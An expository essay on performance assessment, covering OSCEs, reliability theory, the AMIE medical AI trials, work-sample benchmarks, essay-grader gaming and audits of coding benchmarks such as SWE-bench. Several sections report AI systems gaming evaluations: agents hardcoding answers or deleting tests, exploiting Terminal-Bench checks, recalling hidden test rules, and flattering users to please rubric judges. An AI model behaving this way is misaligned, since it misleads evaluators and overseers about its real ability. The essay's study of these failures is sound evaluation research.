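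Ronald Harden and his colleagues at the University of Dundee published an alternative in 1975, the *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE). It replaces the single patient with a circuit of stations, often 8 to 12 of them, according to Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*. A typical station works like this:

1. The candidate reads a task, such as taking a history from a man with chest pain.
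2. An actor plays the patient and gives every candidate the same symptoms and answers.
3. An examiner watches and ticks off items on a checklist, such as whether the candidate asked if the pain spreads to the arm.
4. The examiner may also give a *global rating*, which is an overall judgement of the performance.
5. When the time is up, the candidate moves to the next station.

*Integrating iHEC into standardized residency training for chronic disease management* describes a four-station test on high blood pressure. Trainee doctors spent ten minutes at each station. Across the stations, they took a history, examined the patient and measured blood pressure, interpreted heart tracings and laboratory results, and advised the patient about treatment. Examiners marked each station out of 100 and agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

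Checklists help examiners agree, but candidates can learn to game them. A student who asks every question on a memorized list may collect most of the points without following up on any of the answers. An expert giving a global rating can take this into account. *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence* reports that such ratings reflect students' competence better than checklists do and are still reliable enough to use.

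An average can also hide a dangerous mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites data from one medical school where many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing examinations therefore fail anyone who makes certain critical errors, whatever their other marks.

### Why one task is weak evidence about the next

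The main problem with performance tests is that success on one task only weakly predicts success on another. Richard Shavelson, Gail Baxter and Xiaohong Gao showed this in 1993 for mathematics and hands-on science in elementary schools. Trained examiners mostly agreed about how well a pupil had done a given task. But a pupil who did well on one task often did badly on another, and different pupils struggled with different tasks. The researchers concluded that a dependable score would need many tasks. Peh and colleagues call this the most important empirical result for performance assessment.

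*Generalizability theory* measures the problem by splitting the variation in scores into parts with different causes. If every person does the same *n* tasks, the generalizability coefficient, a form of reliability, is

Eρ² = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₚₜ / n)

The person variance, σ²ₚ, measures how much people differ in overall ability. The person-by-task variance, σ²ₚₜ, measures how much a person's results depend on which tasks they get. In this simple version, it also includes any other random error. Differences in task difficulty that affect everyone equally don't matter, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

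Suppose the person variance is 0.3 and the person-by-task variance is 1.2. With one task, the coefficient is 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.2) = 0.2. With 16 tasks, it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.075) = 0.8, a common target for important decisions.

| Tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.89 |

At ten minutes per station, 16 stations would take each candidate 2 hours and 40 minutes.

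Adding examiners helps much less. Suppose 0.2 of the 1.2 comes from random differences in marking and the other 1.0 from the tasks. A second examiner at each of the 16 stations would halve the marking error but raise reliability only from 0.80 to 0.81. If the same 32 examiners each covered a different station instead, reliability would be 0.89. The close agreement between examiners in the blood pressure circuit therefore does not guarantee that its four stations gave a dependable score.

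### Vermont's portfolios

In the early 1990s, Vermont tried to assess students' real work without setting special tasks. Fourth- and eighth-graders collected portfolios of their writing and mathematics from the school year, and teachers scored them. An evaluation led by Koretz for the research organization RAND found that two readers of the same work often disagreed in the first full year, when the correlations between their scores averaged only about 0.33 to 0.43. Agreement later improved considerably in mathematics but much less in writing.

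Pupils had also done different tasks under different conditions, a problem that better marking could not solve. Teachers chose the assignments and set their own rules about how much pupils could revise and who could help them. A strong portfolio could therefore reflect an able pupil, a good assignment or a lot of help. OSCE stations avoid this problem because everyone does the same task while an examiner watches.

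### AMIE and the patient actors

Google used an OSCE-style test to evaluate the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language model trained to hold medical consultations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 cases from Canada, India and the United Kingdom. An actor played each case twice by text chat, once with a physician and once with AMIE, in random order and without knowing which was which. The physician and AMIE then each listed possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. Three specialists rated every case, and the actors gave their own ratings.

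The specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the researchers counted only its first choice or up to ten. To find out why, they gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It was about as accurate with these as with its own, so it apparently interpreted information better than the physicians but gathered it no better.

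The 30 favourable ratings all describe the same conversations, so they are not independent findings. AMIE's messages were also longer and more structured, which may have made it seem more caring. Few of the cases involved patients with no disease, although much of primary care is ruling disease out.

AMIE had prepared for this kind of test far more than the physicians had. In each round of training it produced 11,686 practice consultations, playing both doctor and patient. It also played a critic that commented on the doctor's empathy, professionalism and questions, which are close to the qualities the raters later judged. The physicians had two practice sessions in a format they seldom used. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians might have done better if they had also trained for it. Some of AMIE's advantage could come from familiarity with the format, although that would not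 easily explain why it made better diagnoses than the physicians when working from their transcripts.

Google then tested AMIE in more varied conditions:

- **Images.** In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors could upload skin photographs, laboratory results and heart tracings.
- **Other clinicians.** *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compared AMIE with early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions.
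- **Repeat visits.** *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* used 100 cases that ran over several visits and compared AMIE with 21 physicians.

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AMIE and ten physicians saw actors by video in 100 cases. Using video removed much of the physicians' disadvantage, although they had to keep their own cameras off. Each case had its own 20-point checklist.

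| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist | 83% | 68% |
| History taking | 86% | 78% |
| Observation and physical examination | 74% | 47% |
| First diagnosis correct | 91% | 77% |

The largest gap was in physical examination. AMIE led patients through a series of movements, while the physicians often relied on questions. A checklist that gives points for such movements rewards thoroughness, but Nagda and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether the movements are worth the patient's time and effort. AMIE also missed some mistakes, such as a patient demonstrating movements with the wrong knee. In separate automated tests, it scored only 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes.

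AMIE has also talked to real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients of a Boston clinic chat with it before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three choices included it in 75%. The 90% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the clinic's physicians received AMIE's list before they saw the patient. Raters who did not know who wrote each treatment plan found AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the physicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

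### Dental knowledge and simulated patients

Other models have done worse when they had to question a patient. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in late 2025. The leading ones scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on multiple-choice questions about dentistry, but about 0.50 in simulated consultations based on real case reports. A Qwen language model played the patients, and GPT-4.1 marked the results.

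These two scores are on different scales, so the models did not necessarily lose half their ability. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, while the consultations were marked with a detailed rubric that included safety points on which a single omission meant a zero. A control experiment provides a better comparison, because the researchers gave the models the whole case at once and marked their plans with the same rubric.

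| Model | Had to question the patient | Received the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The models scored between 0.21 and 0.36 lower when they had to gather the information themselves. VivaBench had found the same weakness in earlier models. Some of the drop may have come from using a simulated patient instead of a human actor. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, so an independent test is needed to confirm MedGPT's first place. AMIE's results suggest that training for consultations can largely overcome the weakness.

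### GDPval and other work samples

*Work-sample* benchmarks apply the same idea to office jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and within each sector they picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and calls for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and each went through at least three human reviews.

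OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation graded a model's work by comparing it with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Style sometimes revealed which work was the model's, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the choice often depended on the grader.

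Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest when GDPval launched in 2025, with graders rating its work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved greatly since then, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval but leaves it out of its main index (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

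More recent results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. But *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12% on a new work-sample benchmark in November 2026. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models that month on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

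GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPval was wrong to choose its sectors by their share of the economy, because the most capable models will matter most in a few fields. How much weight each field should get depends on what the benchmark is for. A benchmark meant to forecast effects on the whole labour market should cover common jobs, while one meant to track the most advanced models can concentrate on harder jobs.

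All of these benchmarks have too few tasks to support detailed claims. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a test taker who tries each task once and succeeds on half.

| Test | Tasks | Margin | Average tasks per group | Margin for one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, text chat | 159 | ±8 | 27 per specialty | ±19 |
| AMIE, video | 100 | ±10 | 20 per clinical area | ±22 |
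| GDPval, public tasks | 220 | ±7 | 5 per occupation | ±44 |
| GDPval, all tasks | 1,320 | ±3 | 30 per occupation | ±18 |
| GDPx | 206 | ±7 | 19 per field | ±23 |

Repeating attempts, adding graders and comparing two test takers on the same tasks all narrow these margins somewhat. Even so, GDPval's public tasks can support a claim about office work in general, but not one that a model is better at accounting than at nursing. Similarly, AMIE's text trial had enough cases to compare AMIE with the physicians as a group, but each physician saw only about eight, too few to rank them individually.

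### What a pass-or-fail mark hides

Many benchmarks for AI agents reduce hours of work to a single pass or fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored the published results of eight benchmarks to see what this leaves out. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, only 3.6 points separated the ten best agents, and no two of them differed significantly.

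The pass mark caused some of these ties. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, each with a numerical score. Those scores separated the ten best models into three distinguishable groups. But when the researchers counted only whether a model had matched the median human contestant, all ten were tied, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all the attempts had beaten the median human, and the pass mark did not measure by how much.

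Raising the pass mark did not solve the problem. When passing required matching the contest winner, the newest models split into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. An attempt that fails a basic check of correctness gets zero. Otherwise its score is

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. J is the quantity that matters, such as a program's speed, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong reference solution. If the reference is four times as fast as the baseline, a program that is twice as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that is 16 times as fast as the baseline scores 2.

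The researchers also repeated 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that agents do by typing commands. The original tests measured quantities such as running time but recorded only whether the agent passed. The researchers recorded the quantities too. Three of the four models had the same number of passes. On one task, these three passed every attempt, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, while the other two had only 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution. The quantities also helped to expose cheating by the fourth model, as two of its attempts passed by exploiting the test and both had unusual values.

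Graded scores help mainly when the best models already pass nearly everything. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests, the pass mark separated the leading models better than the graded score did. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a pass mark. A legal memo or a slide deck has no such quantity, so GDPval can't use graded scores of this kind. Once models regularly beat the human experts, GDPval can compare them with a stronger opponent, as Patwardhan and colleagues suggest.

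### How far realism protects a test

Realistic tasks leave less room for coaching on incidental features of the test. Training a model to write sound financial reports improves its ability, even if the developer's motive is a better benchmark score. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 points by telling it to check the layout of its files before finishing. A real employer would also want files without formatting errors.

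But realistic tasks do little to prevent reallocation. Anyone can get the requests and reference files for GDPval's 220 public tasks. A developer could pay experts to write strong answers and train a model on them, or concentrate on the 44 occupations that GDPval covers and neglect others. OpenAI also published an automated grader that agrees with human experts 66% of the time, and a developer could tune a model to score well with it, including in ways that human experts would not value.

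GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Its requests contain all the necessary context, and the model doesn't have to talk to colleagues or find out what the client really wants. A model could become very good at such well-defined assignments without improving as much at the rest of the job.

Secrecy and variety therefore matter as much for realistic tasks as for ordinary questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave secret test sets more weight in its index that September, explicitly to prevent gaming. It also added AA-Briefcase, a set of private tasks based on office projects lasting several weeks. Secret tasks still need to cover many kinds of work. If a hospital used the same four stations every year and changed only the patients' names, students would soon learn those stations.

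### Cheap repetition and expensive tasks

An evaluator can run a model on the same task many times and erase its memory after each run, whereas a medical student would learn from repeating a station. The 156 runs in Dong and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment cost only about $115. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but establishing high reliability takes many of them. If a model succeeds in ten out of ten runs, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on that task is below 26%, according to a formula that Peh and colleagues use. Concluding that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

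Repetition does much less to show how a model would handle other tasks. In the earlier example, suppose that 0.3 of the person-by-task variance of 1.2 is random variation between a model's runs and the other 0.9 is real unevenness across tasks. With *m* runs of each task, the coefficient becomes

Eρ² = 0.3 / (0.3 + (0.9 + 0.3 / m) / n)

Running each of 16 tasks ten times instead of once raises reliability from 0.80 to 0.84. Using the same 160 runs on 160 different tasks would raise it to 0.98.

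The runs themselves can be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task for that model at its highest setting, so 156 runs would cost over $4,000. But prices fall quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.

Human graders are harder to replace. Grading one model on GDPval's public tasks requires 1,980 comparisons (220 tasks, three attempts and three graders), and each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Even if graders save time by ranking several products together, their work can easily cost more than running the model. When a program can do the grading, the main expense is writing new tasks. Adding new tasks improves both reliability and resistance to gaming more than running the old ones again.

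## Hidden marking criteria and hidden software tests

Examiners mark practical work against written criteria, and teachers who know the criteria can prepare pupils for them directly. Teachers in Vermont did this with mathematics portfolios, which they marked with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with descriptions of weaker and stronger work on each. Some criteria covered problem solving, and others covered communication, including the use of graphs and diagrams. Stecher and Mitchell (1995), in *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, found that many teachers were "teaching to the rubric". One teacher told them, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

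Stecher and Mitchell warned that teachers might neglect important skills the rubric left out and avoid problems that didn't suit it. They also described "preteaching", in which teachers prepared pupils for a portfolio problem by working through similar ones. The rubric also did some good. According to RAND's *Portfolio-driven reform* (1996), a later edition of the study, fourth-grade teachers said they had learned that mathematics is more than computation, and they regularly taught problem solving. But they didn't agree on what problem solving was, so they relied on the rubric to guide their pupils.

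Koretz and Béguin count teaching to the rubric as coaching, because the choice of rubric is often partly arbitrary. If a rubric gives marks for diagrams, for example, a teacher has a reason to make pupils draw one for every problem, even when the diagram doesn't help them solve it.

### Publishing or withholding the criteria

One argument for publishing marking criteria is that keeping them secret unfairly favours students whose teachers or parents can guess them. Students may also learn more when they know what good work looks like. *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier studies and found that students who used rubrics performed about 0.45 standard deviations better on average. Where researchers marked the work with the same rubric that the students saw, some of this sizeable gain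 could come from students writing to the checklist.

The argument for withholding criteria is that students then have to aim for good work rather than for the criteria. *Assessment as Learning?* (Torrance, 2007) studied colleges and workplace training in Britain, where tutors explained detailed criteria to students and coached them through drafts. More students succeeded, but Torrance concluded that complying with the criteria was starting to replace learning. The study did not compare these students with others who had never seen the criteria, so it shows how publishing criteria can harm learning but does not measure the size of the harm.

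Exam boards in England compromise by publishing general objectives in advance and the detailed mark scheme after the exam. Students know which abilities count, but not which points will earn marks on a particular question.

### Essays written to fool a computer

The same problem arises when a computer does the marking. E-rater, an essay-marking program from ETS, measures features that tend to accompany good writing, such as varied sentences, phrases that introduce a new point, and vocabulary related to the topic. It combines these in a formula that predicts the mark a human reader would give, but it does not follow the argument as a reader does. The prediction works well for ordinary essays, but a writer can produce these features without writing a good essay.

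ETS tested how easily this could happen. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) explained to writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write GRE essays that it would mark too high or too low. Two human readers marked the same essays for comparison. The experts were more successful at getting marks that were too high than too low. The best-known essay repeated a few paragraphs 37 times and received the top mark from e-rater, while the human readers marked it near the bottom of the scale. The researchers concluded that e-rater should not be the only marker in a high-stakes test.

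Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, later tested e-rater with ETS's permission. Winerip (2012) reported the results in the New York Times article *Facing a Robo-Grader? Just Keep Obfuscating Mellifluously*. A 716-word essay that Perelman had padded with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences received 6 out of 6, while a well-argued essay of 567 words received 5. Human markers may reward length too. In 2005 Perelman examined published sample essays from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and said that anyone who marked them by length alone would be right over 90% of the time.

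In 2014 Perelman and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that IntelliMetric, a rival of e-rater, gave one of these essays 5.4 out of 6. ETS researchers responded in 2018 with a filter that detects BABEL's output, but a person who pads an otherwise sensible essay is harder to catch. For the GRE, ETS used e-rater alongside a human reader, who would notice an essay that made no sense.

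The experts in the 2001 study knew in detail how e-rater worked. Perelman could also learn a lot by submitting essays and looking at the marks. Keeping a formula secret therefore gives limited protection if people can have many essays marked, just as published scores gradually reveal information about a secret test set.

### How coding benchmarks hide the grader

Coding benchmarks usually mark a program by running it. A *hidden test* is a program that grades submitted code using checks the test taker cannot see. Suppose a visible test checks that a function returns 12 for the input 3. An AI agent could pass by adding the line "if the input is 3, return 12", without making the function work for any other number. It could also delete the test. Hiding the test leaves the agent little choice but to write code that works in general.

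Agents do take such shortcuts. To measure how often, the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* changes visible tests to contradict the task, so an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that some leading models cheated in most cases and that more capable models generally cheated more.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a well-known example of hidden testing. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each one starts from a bug report or feature request that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already dealt with. The benchmark works as follows:

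1. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code as it was before the fix.
2. It changes the code.
3. The benchmark runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed.
4. It also runs tests that passed before the fix and should still pass, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

The agent succeeds only if every test passes. It never sees the tests, which mostly come from the same code change as the developers' own fix.

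An agent can still game hidden tests if it can find the answer elsewhere. NIST reports that some agents searched a project's recorded history and found information about its later code. Evaluators can remove that history, but not what a model already learned in training.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024, it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

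OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
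| Tests check for something the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The first fault affected a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to produce diagrams that show the type of each value, such as text or a number. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that does not appear in the task description. A solution that produces correct diagrams but gives the function another name fails before the tests examine its output.

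A task from SymPy, a mathematics program, has the second fault. In the task description, the bug is that a function for solving xⁿ = a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original programmer fixed two other problems at the same time, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there was little room left for honest improvement. A model could still pass some of the 82 by happening to choose the right function name.

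OpenAI's criticism of this benchmark deserves scrutiny because OpenAI sells models that are compared on it. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the public code, and some of its evidence of contamination comes from its own model.

### Fixes reproduced from memory

A model that has memorized the original fix may also meet requirements that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's researchers became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks they had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a tool for building websites. The task's tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then included one.

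OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns for each task and could change its approach based on the replies. All three models reproduced details of some fixes:

- **GPT-5.2** received part of one sentence from a task description and gave the exact condition that the fix had added.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
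- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identification number, and reproduced details of the description and the corrected line of code.

GPT-5 had the official fixes while it asked its questions, so it could have revealed parts of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and then reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The published examples are convincing, particularly Gemini's, because an identification number contains almost no information about the code. They don't show what share of the benchmark each model had memorized.

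The faulty tests made memorization more valuable. A good programmer can complete a fair task without having seen the fix, but when the tests require a name that nobody could work out, a model that remembers the fix has a large advantage over an equally good one that doesn't. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination in OpenAI's questioning.

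### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and their judgements classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

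Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced but a programmer could not reasonably infer from the project. Other prompts were misleading, and some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. Other tests had the opposite problem and checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged this last fault to be the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

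The scores suggest that models were passing some of the broken tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the agents and researcher were right, about 23.3% of tasks (27.4% minus 4.1%) had a fault that could make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score 76.7%, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of the faulty tasks. It may have guessed from the project's style what the tests required, or remembered the original code, but we can't tell which from the total score.

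Both benchmarks have this weakness because the original programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. The tests did not have to accept every correct solution. DeepSWE, whose tasks Datacurve wrote from scratch, avoids part of the problem.

### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

A model may also learn the grading rules themselves. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (summarized in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*). In 23.3% of its attempts, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the newer model kept following the old rule.

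The edited task is especially strong evidence because an experienced programmer might guess an unstated rule from the original task, but would have no reason to follow it after the instructions contradicted it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a replication on version 4.0 of the benchmark, after the Terminal-Bench team had repaired some tasks and removed those that had become too easy. The researchers first let each model work normally. In a separate test, they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to get the model to start listing its instructions. Another model checked the results for hidden rules. The table shows the number of tasks in which it found at least one.

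| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When led to list its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

In one task, the model had to write four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden test sets a lowest and highest note for each voice, but the task doesn't mention any limits. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges as if they were in its instructions. Any trained musician knows roughly how high a tenor can sing, so the model could have worked out approximate ranges. Matching every limit exactly is harder, although the model might have learned the same figures from a music textbook.

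In another task, about radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation but rejected it on the mistaken grounds that its instructions forbade it. Its answer passed the hidden test.

The result from when the models were solving tasks matters more, because nobody had prompted them to recall anything. It rests on only ten tasks, with one attempt at each. If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The second result is larger, but leading a model to list its instructions may also encourage it to invent some. In either case, the checking model could have mistaken a lucky guess for a memory, and some of Kimi K3's six tasks may be such guesses.

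None of this shows how the model learned the rules. Its developers may have trained it on text that included the test files, or on the tasks themselves, rewarding attempts that passed. A model rewarded this way can learn a hidden rule without reading the test, just as Perelman learned what e-rater rewarded, though finding the exact limits of four voices would take many attempts.

Guessing a test's hidden rules is different from remembering them. The older Kimi K3 recited almost no hidden rules on Terminal-Bench, but LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that it put considerable effort into guessing them on the biology software company's own benchmarks. In 2,544 attempts, the model often mentioned a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and spent much of its reasoning trying to infer what the test's author intended.

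### Benchmarks marked by rubric

Software tests can't mark medical advice or a research project, so evaluators have turned to detailed rubrics. In *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. There are 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which ones an answer meets, and the answer's score is

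score = points earned / highest possible points

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about allergies and 5 for explaining the likely cause, and takes off 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 15/20, or 75%. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends the dangerous dose scores 12/20, or 60%. A respectable overall score can therefore hide a dangerous mistake, as it can in the OSCE.

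This scoring also favours long answers. Each extra piece of advice may meet another criterion, and it loses no points unless it is harmful or the physician included a penalty for padding. OpenAI published the conversations and their rubrics, so anyone can study what earns points. The language model that did the marking agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that doesn't rule out gaming. E-rater also predicted human marks well until people wrote essays to fool it.

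*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers by writing and running all the code themselves. The researchers wrote a rubric for each paper with help from its authors. Each rubric is a tree that splits the project into smaller and smaller parts, ending in requirements that the judge marks as met or not met. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements in total, or about 416 per paper. The score for each larger part is a weighted average of the scores for the parts directly below it. For example, if a larger part has two parts below it that score 60% and 0%, and the first has twice the weight of the second, the larger part scores 40%.

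Agents in PaperBench don't see the rubric while they work. They have to decide from the paper what a successful reproduction requires, as a researcher would. Hiding the rubric is reasonable because the paper contains the information and deciding what matters is part of the job. The best agent scored 21.0% when PaperBench was released. Each rubric took an expert several full days to write, so replacing one after developers have studied it would be expensive.

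The choice of judge also affects the marks. *K-Bench* (2026) tests models on real scientific requests, and three language models mark the results. Two of these judges are also among the models being compared. The judges' marks differed by as much as 1.0 point, and no human scored any of the work, so nobody knows which judge came closest to the marks a scientist would have given. A developer who knew which models were judging could prepare a model for what those judges tend to reward, as well as for the rubric.

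### Training a model against a rubric

Developers now use rubrics for training as well as testing. The model writes several answers to a question, and a judge marks each one against the rubric. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with the highest marks. This is a direct form of teaching to the rubric, and it can cover many thousands of questions.

Training a model with rubrics can produce real improvement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained this way with one whose judge gave a single overall rating. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the gain there could partly reflect skill at satisfying them. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice and gives no credit for presentation, so the smaller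 gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

Models also learn to exploit their judges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that their model had begun to open its answers by complimenting the user's question, and to praise its own answers. Neither habit improved the answers. The researchers added rules to penalize both habits, which they could do only because they had noticed them while reading the answers.

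Baichuan-M2, a medical model from 2025, was trained with simulated patients and automatically generated rubrics. It scored above 32% on an especially difficult set of HealthBench conversations, a level only GPT-5 had exceeded at the time. In the dental consultations described earlier, however, it came fifth of six models, whether it had to question the patient or received the whole case. This doesn't prove that its HealthBench score was inflated, because the other models were mostly newer and larger and dentistry is a narrow field, but it suggests that a high HealthBench score is a weak guide to performance on a different medical test.

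How quality changes as training continues is easier to study in an artificial setting. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one scoring model as the true measure of quality. They trained other scoring models to imitate it, and then optimized answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When they simply generated many answers and kept the one that the imitation liked best, the change in true quality followed the formula

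R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would usually write, and α and β depend on the scoring model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, true quality has risen by 1.25 when d reaches 2.5, but the whole gain has disappeared by the time d reaches 5.

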